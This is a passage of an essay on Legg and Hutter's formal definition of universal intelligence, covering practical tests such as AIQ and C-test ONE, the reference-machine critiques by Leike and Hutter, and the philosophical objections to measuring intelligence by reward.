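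Legg's theorems apply to language models too. For any model, one can build a sequence it predicts badly by always choosing the token to which it assigns the lowest probability. Generating that sequence requires a copy of the model, which could take 1.6 trillion bits for 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so nobody is likely to come across it by accident.

Language models do little to confirm the theorems either. They are large partly because they have to store a great many facts, so their size is weak evidence that powerful predictors must be complex. Nobody has shown that human text resembles the sequences in Legg's proofs. The models' history fits his expectation that progress would come mainly from experiment, but a likelier explanation than Gödel incompleteness is that training large networks was easier than working out in advance what they would learn.

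## Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, so a practical test has to estimate it by running the agent in a sample of environments for a limited time.

Legg and Joel Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which gives DeepMind as Legg's affiliation. They named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, although they admit that it isn't a quotient. (Neither is IQ any longer.)

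### Random programs as environments

The obvious approach would be to choose some environments and work out the weight 2^(−K) for each. AIQ avoids computing K by generating programs at random, with one coin flip per bit. Short programs come up more often, so the sample already has roughly the right weights, and the score is a plain average:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ), added up over the N sampled programs

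V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward the agent π collects in one run of the program pᵢ. An environment's weight now comes from every program that produces it, whereas Υ counts only the shortest, though the shortest still adds the most weight. This saves a great deal of computing because the tester doesn't have to find the shortest program. The C-Test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The drawback is that the tester knows only the length of one program for an environment, not how complex the environment is.

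Legg and Veness wrote their environments in BF, a language with eight symbols. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, raises or lowers the number in a cell, repeats a loop until a cell reaches zero, reads from an input tape and writes to an output tape. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could include chance.

At each step, the test puts the agent's actions on the input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward and the next is the observation. In the standard version each cell holds a number from 0 to 4, so the agent has five possible actions and five possible observations. The test rescales the reward so that 0 becomes −100 and 4 becomes +100.

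The program `,..` is a simple example. The comma reads the agent's latest action, and each full stop writes it out, first as the reward and then as the observation. An agent that discovers this can get a reward of 100 at every step by always choosing action 4.

Many random programs never finish, so AIQ allows each program 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discards any that take longer. If a program tries to write more numbers than the test needs, its turn ends. With these rules, about 90% of programs stay within the limit. The limit excludes environments that need a lot of computation, but raising it had no measurable effect on the scores. Legg and Veness also discard programs that never read the agent's actions or never write anything.

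### Balanced rewards and sampling error

Some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. To stop these from inflating the scores, AIQ adds a random bit to each program that determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed. A program that always gives a reward of 100 is matched by one that always gives −100, and together they add nothing to any agent's score. If an agent acts at random, its expected rewards from the two versions of any program cancel out, so its AIQ is zero. To score above zero, an agent has to learn which actions are rewarded.

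AIQ also drops the cap on total reward, because there is no practical way to know whether a random program will stay under it. Legg and Veness instead ran every environment for a fixed number of steps and counted all the steps equally. Discounting would have kept the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned most. With a fixed number of steps, however, the score depends on the length of the run, which is the kind of free parameter that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

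A random sample may happen to suit one agent better than another. Legg and Veness used several standard techniques to reduce this error:

- They divided the programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contained, sampled more from the groups where scores varied most, and corrected for this in the average. This made the test about four times as efficient.
- When comparing two agents, they ran both on the same programs.
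- They ran every program with its twin, so that good and bad luck partly cancelled out. For most agents this improved efficiency by less than half.

Programs of ten symbols or fewer make up almost 40% of the distribution but only about 20% of the sample after the first of these adjustments, which shifted more of the effort to programs of 20 to 40 symbols. Legg and Veness looked through some of the environments and found that those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while they could not understand many of those with around 30.

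### What the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents, which finished in this order, from lowest to highest, in runs of 100,000 steps:

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | at random |
| Freq | usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
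| Q(λ) | does the same, but also updates its estimates for earlier steps |
| HLQ(λ) | is similar to Q(λ), with Hutter and Legg's automatic learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | uses the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI |

In each test, Legg and Veness ran every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower, on 10,000 sampled programs. They tried many settings for each learning agent and reported the best. Scores fell in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Letting MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each move raised its score, but lengthening its memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8.

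This was the order Legg and Veness expected, and it gives some support to the informal rankings in Legg and Hutter's papers. For instance, agents that use their observations beat one that ignores them. But it is fairly weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. Most of the agents are refinements of the one before, so almost any test that rewards learning in small games would probably rank them similarly. It would be stronger evidence if AIQ had correctly ranked very different agents whose order nobody was sure of beforehand. Legg and Veness say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected.

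### Running AIQ again

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher at the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiments with a new sample of programs. His slides, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016), compare the best scores with the originals. In runs of 100,000 steps, the four simpler learning agents each scored about one point lower. MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower in those runs but 3.5 points higher in runs of 1,000 steps. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI. The order of the agents stayed the same.

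He then tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. The average score in the longest runs was 47.5. One group that planned only one step ahead, explored at a fixed rate and had long memories averaged 26.8. The best group, which planned further ahead, explored less over time and had short memories, averaged 51.9. Vadinský notes that the settings affected scores more than the choice of agent did. An AIQ score therefore depends partly on how much effort someone has put into tuning the agent for the test.

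The replication also contradicted Legg and Veness's report that using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5 gave much the same results. Vadinský found that more symbols lowered the score of every agent except Freq, with an especially large drop for MC-AIXI, and changed the agents' ranking. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. In the published study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), he concludes that AIQ seems reliable overall but is sensitive to its settings and may not be complex enough, because the differences between agents are small. Even so, in his review of the field that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), he judged AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

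A later experiment also suggests that the standard version is too simple. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested VPG and PPO, two deep reinforcement learning methods that train neural networks to choose actions. With enough training, their best scores were similar to those of Q-learning, which dates from 1989. Vadinský and Zeman take the results as a sign that AIQ is useful, partly because it reproduced known differences in how fast the methods learn. But neural networks are most helpful when there are too many situations to list in a table. With five observations and five actions, a table needs only 25 entries, so the test is unlikely to reveal much of their advantage.

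### A test that adapts to the agent

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had already proposed a different kind of test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted it to work for a person, an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial, at any speed and any level of ability. The tester could stop this *anytime* test at any moment and still get a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

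Their main change was to adapt the difficulty to the subject, giving more complex environments to an agent that does well and simpler ones to an agent that struggles. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain that if environments were sampled by simplicity alone, one with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time. If the tester removed the repeats, the sample would be little more than a list of environments in order of complexity. They also question whether an agent that solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above it is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

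Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore give complex environments more weight than Υ does. They also exclude environments that cannot tell agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward. An agent may make a mistake that it can't undo, but its actions must always continue to affect its rewards. This rules out Hutter's Heaven and Hell, where nothing matters after the choice of door. Rewards range from −1 to 1, the score is the average reward per step, and an agent that acts at random should average zero. (AIQ's zero baseline follows their suggestion.)

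These changes make the test more efficient but take it further from Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone also has to choose a set of environments that meets all the conditions.

### Twenty people and a table

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test, without adaptive difficulty, on 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department.

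Each environment was a small network of cells, which the people saw as coloured squares. Two symbols, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a fixed, repeating sequence. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see both symbols but didn't know which was which, and had to work out where to move to collect the positive rewards and avoid the negative ones. A test consisted of seven environments of 3 to 9 cells each, with 350 moves in all. Each person took a different test, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests.

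| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good. But the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, which rules out a large human advantage. People were probably ahead by no more than 0.05, if at all. Both earned lower rewards in more complex environments, as the theory predicts.

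This result is a problem for a test meant to be universal. Q-learning fills in a table of numbers and can do very little that a person can do. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider it very intelligent and that the scores don't reflect the real difference between it and people. They compare the result with the earlier finding that a simple program could get a respectable IQ score. A test that works well for comparing people with each other, or programs with each other, may still fail to measure both on one scale.

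Part of the problem is how Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran the test. They chose Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 practice sessions each, with random environments of various sizes, but gave the people only a page of instructions. The environments were also much narrower than Legg and Hutter's, because Good and Evil never reacted to the subject and moved by a simple random process rather than by programs in a full programming language. Legg and Veness objected that this departed significantly from universal intelligence, and suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

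But better sampling might not solve the problem. Legg and Hutter had suspected that people might not score much higher on Υ than some machine learning algorithms. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the weights. In their view, favouring simple programs makes very simple patterns likely and allows almost no rich interaction, even in the complex environments. They would give more weight to environments that contain other agents, or where knowledge from one task helps with the next.

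The experiment did not measure Υ, so it is stronger evidence against the test than against the definition. It still raises a problem for Legg and Hutter, because if people would score about the same as Q-learning on Υ, then Υ measures something other than what most people mean by intelligence. If people would score far higher, someone needs to show which environments make the difference and that these have enough weight to matter.

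### Language models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published AIQ or anytime test scores for a language model, perhaps partly because of the computation required. At Legg and Veness's settings, 10,000 programs of 100,000 steps each require a billion actions. That is easy for a program that looks up each action in a table, but a language model would need far more computation because it has to generate text each time. Shorter runs would be feasible but would provide less evidence about learning over long periods.

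The closest recent work returns to predicting sequences. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes C-test ONE, a successor to his C-Test that uses a language model as the reference machine. The "programs" are hints in ordinary language, and the difficulty of continuing a sequence is

Kt = min [ c(hint | terms shown) + log₂(tokens used) ]

Here *c* is the number of bits needed to specify the hint, which is lower when the reference model assigns the hint a higher probability after seeing the sequence. The second part counts the text the model generates while working out the answer, and the minimum is over all hints that lead it to the right continuation. If the model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 unaided, *c* is zero. For a sequence that combines British noble ranks with the colours of the rainbow, the hint "British peerage and ROYGBIV colors" takes 54 bits.

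The examiner can be weaker than the models it tests, because it starts with the rule and only has to check that a hint works. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, Hernández-Orallo obtained 51 usable questions and gave them to twelve language models. Each model had to get the next five terms exactly right. These are the results for five of them, read from curves fitted to their answers:

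| Model | Difficulty at which it solves two-thirds | Difficulty at which it solves one-third |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 bits | 131 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits |

The hardest question had a difficulty of about 380 bits, so the test could still measure stronger models, although it has few questions that hard. Across all twelve models, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. The models' abilities also correlated fairly well (0.76) with Epoch AI's index of general capability.

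Three questions had the same flaw as 2, 4, 6, 8. One used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number. The five terms shown were all below 10, so they fit the ordinary Fibonacci sequence equally well, and the models continued that instead. Leaving out the three flawed questions strengthens the correlation with difficulty to −0.84.

These results suggest that complexity can predict which problems language models find hard, at least for sequences. But C-test ONE gives up the aim of neutrality between humans and other minds, because its reference machine has learned from human text and its questions draw mainly on Western culture. Legg and Veness had considered a similar reference machine for AIQ, one that was complex and resembled the real world, but chose a simple one because it was easier to build. Models taking C-test ONE also only have to predict and never have to act, a limitation Legg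 and Hutter saw in the original C-Test. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the game's solution rather than its description.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, also test language models with ideas from algorithmic information theory, but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading models are still far from general intelligence and often score at similar levels. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and does not check that each has only one reasonable continuation. He also points out that, in its main finding, models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence". For a short string with little pattern, that may well be the shortest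 program, so this finding alone is weak evidence that the models lack general intelligence.

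## Do the simplicity weights make the score arbitrary?

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the assumptions that the choice of reference machine hardly matters and that simple environments should count for more than complex ones. Critics have challenged both, and Hutter co-wrote the most damaging results about the reference machine.

### How changing the machine can reverse a ranking

People usually cite the *invariance theorem* as the reason not to worry about the choice of reference machine. If programs of at most *c* bits can translate between two machines in both directions, switching machines changes any complexity by at most *c* bits and any weight 2^(−K) by at most a factor of 2^c.

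This is reassuring for prediction, because changing the machine raises Solomonoff's limit on the total error by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible over a long sequence. An intelligence score is a single sum with the weights fixed at the start, so the effect of changing the machine doesn't fade in the same way. The change can also alter the ranking of agents, because it can multiply the weights of different environments by different factors instead of by a common factor that would preserve the ranking.

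Suppose there are only two environments, a copying game and an alternating game. One agent, the copier, has a value of 0.9 in the copying game and 0.2 in the alternating game. Another, the alternator, has values of 0.3 and 0.8.

| Reference machine | Complexity of copying game | Complexity of alternating game | Copier's score | Alternator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 8 bits | 0.029 | 0.013 |
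| B | 8 bits | 5 bits | 0.010 | 0.026 |

Each agent more than doubles the other's score on the machine that suits it, although the complexities differ by only three bits.

The theorem does guarantee that a very large lead survives a change of machine. The change could at worst divide the leader's score by 2^c and multiply the other agent's by 2^c, so the leader stays ahead if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's. But leads that large hardly ever exist, because one environment gives a total reward of 1 whatever the agent does. If that environment's program takes 20 bits, every agent scores at least 2^(−20), and no agent can score more than about a million times as much as another. The guarantee would then apply only if the translator were shorter than ten bits.

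### Legg and Hutter's remedies

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking could change with the machine. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by restricting its number of internal states and tape symbols. They also thought natural choices of machine would have little effect on the ranking of their simple example agents.

A very small machine has little room for a built-in bias toward odd environments, so this remedy would exclude the most contrived machines, but it would not single one out. Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by imagining a random walk from one universal machine to another, in which a move is more likely when the translator between the two machines is shorter. If the walk settled into stable probabilities, they could show which machines were the most natural, but Leike and Hutter report that no such probabilities exist.

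Legg's thesis adds the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's suggestion that agents keep their memory from one test environment to the next. An intelligent agent would gradually learn which kinds of environment the machine gives more weight, so a bad start on an unfamiliar machine would matter less. But the environments would still come from that machine, and the score would now depend on their order and number. In the same chapter, Legg warns that a tester who works through the programs from short to long must reset the agent each time, or the agent could cheat by learning the tester's method. That kind of cheating is hard to distinguish from adapting to the machine.

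There is also some evidence that ordinary choices matter. The agents' ranking changed when Vadinský changed the number of tape symbols in AIQ, but so did the number of actions and observations available to them.

### How to build a machine that ruins AIXI

Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a bad choice can do. They start with an ordinary machine, whose weighted mixture of environments is ξ, and pick any computable policy, however foolish. "Always pull the left lever" will do. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, ν stops giving rewards forever. Finally, they build a new machine with the mixture

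ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal machine. Leike and Hutter call its weights a *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell keeps AIXI faithful to an arbitrary policy.

While AIXI pulls the left lever, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its observations can't shift any weight between them. AIXI assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to losing all future reward if it pulls the right lever. Even if ξ predicted the maximum reward of 1 for pulling right, that action would be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε at 0.01, AIXI therefore keeps pulling left as long as ξ predicts more than 1% of the maximum future reward for doing so. It would never learn that the right lever gave more reward, even if it gave twenty times as much.

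The same construction works for predicting a sequence. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and get a third of the bits right, whereas tossing a coin would get half. The construction doesn't work on an AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, because it relies on threatening later rewards.

Requiring a short translator would not reliably exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that the bad machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to contain descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but none of these descriptions has to be long. Leike and Hutter also point out that a limit on translators would only shift the problem to choosing the machine from which to measure them.

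### Almost any score for almost any agent

An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is calculated with an ordinary machine. Even an agent that does nothing can score very close to the maximum if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it.

It is even easier to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure's reference machine so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose a trap environment gives a total reward of 0 to any agent that takes AIXI's first action and 1 to any agent that takes another. On a reference machine where the trap's program is one bit long and every other program is at least 20 bits longer than on the original machine, AIXI scores less than a millionth, and an agent that avoids the trap scores at least a half. Leike and Hutter give this argument for discounted rewards, but this example shows that it also works with Legg and Hutter's cap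 on total reward.

Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural, and nobody would choose such a machine by accident. Their results show that universality alone is not enough to make a machine sensible, and nobody has found a sufficient condition. They don't show that two sensible machines would give very different scores.

### What is left of AIXI's first place

AIXI is still the most intelligent agent if it uses the same machine as the measure, but this follows from how Legg and Hutter define both. AIXI is also Pareto optimal whichever machine is used, but so is every other agent. Restricting the test to simpler environments may not help, because the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof need only a finite number of states.

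For any universal machine, AIXI's predictions about the rewards from its own actions become accurate, and the self-optimising result for ergodic Markov decision processes still holds. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of machine.

Even with a good reference machine, AIXI would not be the best agent for every job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better here. For example, people would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI while it was still learning about roads.

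*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up a single scale for all agents.

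### Why should simple environments count most?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they would still face Samuel Alexander's objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments of up to about 100 bits almost entirely determine the score. The exact figure depends on the machine, but some version of the objection applies to any set of weights, because if infinitely many weights have a finite total, a finite number of environments must account for 99% of it.

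For the same reason, any such weights have to favour simplicity eventually. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given level, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. This partly defends Legg and Hutter, but it doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit, and it would allow someone to give most of the weight to a single environment with a complexity of a billion bits.

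The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) make a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor because they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that scientists find simple and complex things side by side, as when particles form galaxies, organic molecules form mammals, and individual people form nations.

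The charge of vagueness doesn't quite fit Legg and Hutter, since K is exact once someone has fixed the machine, although the choice of machine is still vague. The examples from science are also weaker than they look, because K measures the length of a rule, and a short rule can produce something very complicated. However, Dominitz and Manski are right that none of this makes simple environments more likely.

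One can defend a preference for simplicity without claiming that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski cite Sterkenburg, who argues from statistical learning theory that Occam's razor is a means to good predictions, without assuming that the best hypothesis is simple. Solomonoff's error limit allows a similar defence, because it holds for every computable rule, and a more complex rule only raises the limit.

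That defence works for prediction, where the next bit always arrives and can correct a mistake. It works much less well when data are missing, which is Dominitz and Manski's main concern. In the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, more than 40% of income data can be missing because people don't answer. Interviewing more people won't help if the same share of them refuse. Researchers often assume that people who refuse have similar incomes to comparable people who answer, but they can't confirm this from the answers they have.

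AIXI can't observe what would have happened if it had pulled the lever it never pulls, much as nobody in a medical trial can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. AIXI's starting weights matter most in these cases, and a preference for simplicity doesn't ensure that the weights are right.

### Can one do without weights?

Dominitz and Manski recommend decision theory for thinking about intelligence. It starts with a set of possible actions and a set of possible states of the world. The first step is to discard any action that another action *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. There is usually no single best way to choose among the remaining actions. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

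If the choice is between agents and the states are all computable environments, the first step rules out no agents. Every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent dominates it. Judging agents by their worst result doesn't separate them either, because some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero.

One could instead compare agents by how far each can fall short of the best possible result, but for any agent, one can build an environment that gives it almost nothing and a rival the full reward. So Dominitz and Manski's criticism doesn't lead to an obvious replacement for Υ. Ranking agents across all computable environments requires weights or some other way of deciding which environments matter.

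### No Free Lunch with unequal weights

Legg and Hutter replied to the No Free Lunch objection by pointing out that the theorems assume equal weights. But another of Leike and Hutter's machines shows that unequal weights aren't always enough to make learning worthwhile.

This machine is for an agent with two actions, where only a fixed number of steps, *m*, count toward the score. Every program begins with a key of *m* extra bits, one for each step. At each step, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program if the bit is 0, and the other action if it is 1. All keys are equally likely, so the rest of the program receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every agent therefore gets the same score, even though some environments have far more weight than others.

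The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and an agent with a longer life would need a different machine. But it shows that the reply to the No Free Lunch objection depends on which machine supplies the weights. Hibbard's *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) likewise concludes that the measure can be unbiased only if the machine is constrained in some way.

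David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved the best-known No Free Lunch theorems for optimisation, said that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems. Υ can be understood in the same way, since a high score means that the agent does well in the environments the reference machine weights most heavily. Whether this amounts to general intelligence depends on how good the weights are.

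Legg and Hutter also wondered whether a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. They noted that if people scored above such a limit, something in them would have to be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter's work rules out a limit for computable agents in general, because a program can store AIXI's first moves in a table and, with a large enough table, score as close to AIXI as one likes. There could still be a limit for machines of realistic size.

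### Treating reward and punishment alike

Alexander and Hutter propose a condition that a good reference machine should meet. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and define a mirror image, or *dual*, of every agent and environment. The dual of an environment, μ̄, reverses the sign of every reward. The dual of an agent, π̄, acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. When both are reversed, the actions are the same and the total changes sign:

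V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

They then require the machine to give each environment the same complexity as its dual. They do this by starting every program with an extra bit that specifies whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments, much as AIQ does. An agent and its dual therefore have opposite scores, Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which is the score of any agent that ignores its rewards. For example, an agent that always presses the same button may do well in one environment, but it does equally badly in the dual, which has the same weight. On Legg and Hutter's original scale, such an agent has a positive score that depends on the machine.

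Symmetry removes some of the scope for rigging the score. In the trap that defeats AIXI on its first move, the agent doesn't yet know whether it is in the trap or its dual, so the gain from avoiding one cancels the loss from avoiding the other. But a small change makes the trap work again. If the trap started with a reward of 0.01, the dual would start with −0.01, and a rival agent could use this difference to collect the reward in one and avoid the punishment in the other. Alexander and Hutter also show that any universal machine can be made symmetric with a suitable encoding, so many candidates remain.

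Allowing punishments also creates problems. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, the total never settles on a value, so the measure has to exclude that environment. It may also be impossible to compute whether an agent scores above or below zero. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which the answer depends on whether a program the agent chooses ever halts. They don't know whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

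Alexander and Hutter also question whether a negative score means a lack of intelligence. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers. One could ignore the minus sign and measure how consistently an agent pushes its rewards to either extreme. They regard this as an equally valid measure of something other than performance.

Their method extends to other symmetries, such as giving environments the same complexity when they differ only in the names of the actions. This is harmless as long as the names stay fixed, because the agent can learn them. Leike and Hutter's machine with the key goes further and relabels the actions independently at every step. With that much symmetry, the agent has nothing to learn and the score can't measure intelligence.

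### Comparing agents by election

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander drops numerical scores and complexity and only compares agents in pairs. He treats each environment as a voter that picks agent A over agent B if A earns more reward there. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

The difficulty is in counting infinitely many votes. Alexander uses an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. It has to meet four conditions:

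- the empty set doesn't win
- adding voters to a winning set leaves it a winning set
- the voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set
- for any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

A *free* ultrafilter also prevents any single voter from deciding every election. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting implies that this is impossible with finitely many voters, but it is possible with infinitely many. Alexander has good reason to avoid such a dictator, because in any single environment an agent that replays a memorised list of actions can match the best learner.

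This method ranks agents consistently, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Alexander also proves results about it that he doubts anyone will prove about Υ. For example, suppose a team acts as A when the first observation is an even number and as B when it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, then the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′.

This could fail with a numerical score. A might do slightly worse than A′ in the even environments but much better in the odd ones, and so get the higher total. The team would then use A only in the even environments, where it does worse than A′.

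The ultrafilter also removes the excessive influence of simple environments, but it can leave them with no influence at all. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of voters can win or change a result. There are only finitely many environments of up to 100 bits, so if the list of voters doesn't repeat any of them, an agent could fail in all of them without affecting its rank.

The method also requires an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. That choice determines whether the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning set, and performance in the rest is then ignored. If the even environments form the winning set, a team of A and B ties with A however badly B plays. A different ultrafilter could reverse this. Alexander accepts that different choices may measure different kinds of intelligence. Anyone can write down a reference machine, but mathematicians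 have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter, so his method cannot be used to compare two actual programs.

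## Is collecting reward what intelligence is?

Even if the environments were weighted perfectly, the reward an agent collects might not measure its intelligence. Critics have objected to five choices in Legg and Hutter's formula. It scores an agent only on its behaviour, regardless of how much computation the agent uses, and the agent's goals come from outside. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment and includes every computable environment, however unlike our own.

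### Behaviour as the only evidence

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a table, where its programmers have written a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. Nobody could build it, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³¹ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If "Blockhead", as philosophers call it, behaves intelligently without being intelligent, then intelligence requires more than behaviour.

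Υ is open to the Blockhead objection, since a large enough lookup table of AIXI's moves can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Legg accepts this. An agent with a very high Υ works well in a wide range of environments by definition, and he doesn't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. David Dowe suggested excluding the table by requiring a compressed representation of the subject as well as good behaviour. That would mean looking inside the agent, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

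Blockhead seems odd largely because of where its table came from. Someone had to work out all those replies, and Block thought the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. This is a good reason not to call the table intelligent, but it doesn't make the score an inaccurate measure of what the table can do.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. Notes in Chinese come in, and the person follows the rules to write replies that seem fluent to a Chinese speaker outside. The person understands neither the notes nor the replies, and Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

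Legg replies that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it doesn't matter in practice, and it isn't clear how to define it. If it does make a difference, Υ already measures it in part. He says the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, and he expects imagination and creativity to help an agent adapt. This doesn't refute Searle, who assumes that the Chinese room performs perfectly. But someone can accept both Searle's argument and the formula, as long as they don't take a high score as proof of a mind.

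The opposite problem is intelligence that produces no behaviour. A person thinking about a problem in a dark room achieves nothing there. Stephen Hawking would have achieved little without his wheelchair and talking computer, and a bored child may rush through an IQ test to go out and play. Legg answers that when people call an agent intelligent, they mean it would do well in some reasonable test. A blind person may need an oral test, the child may need a bribe, and a brain in a vat would need a suitable interface. If an agent would fail every such test, Legg considers its supposed intelligence meaningless because it has no consequences.

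That is how people normally use the word, but the formula has no term for "some reasonable test". It takes the agent's inputs and outputs as given, so Hawking with his computer and Hawking without it are two agents with very different scores. Letting the tester choose the interface creates another problem, because the interface itself could supply the intelligence. One with a built-in chess program could make a potato play like a grandmaster. A limit on the interface's complexity might prevent this, but Legg leaves "reasonable" undefined.

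### Does it matter how much the agent computes?

Several of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's survey mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang considers the shortage essential because intelligence exists to decide what is worth thinking about, and a system with unlimited resources, such as AIXI, can check every possibility and never has to decide. In 2010 Goertzel proposed a formal measure that divides what an agent achieves by the computing resources it uses.

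Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent faces them anyway, so the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. (A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a person's about 1,400, so a score per gram would make the rat 700 times as intelligent.)

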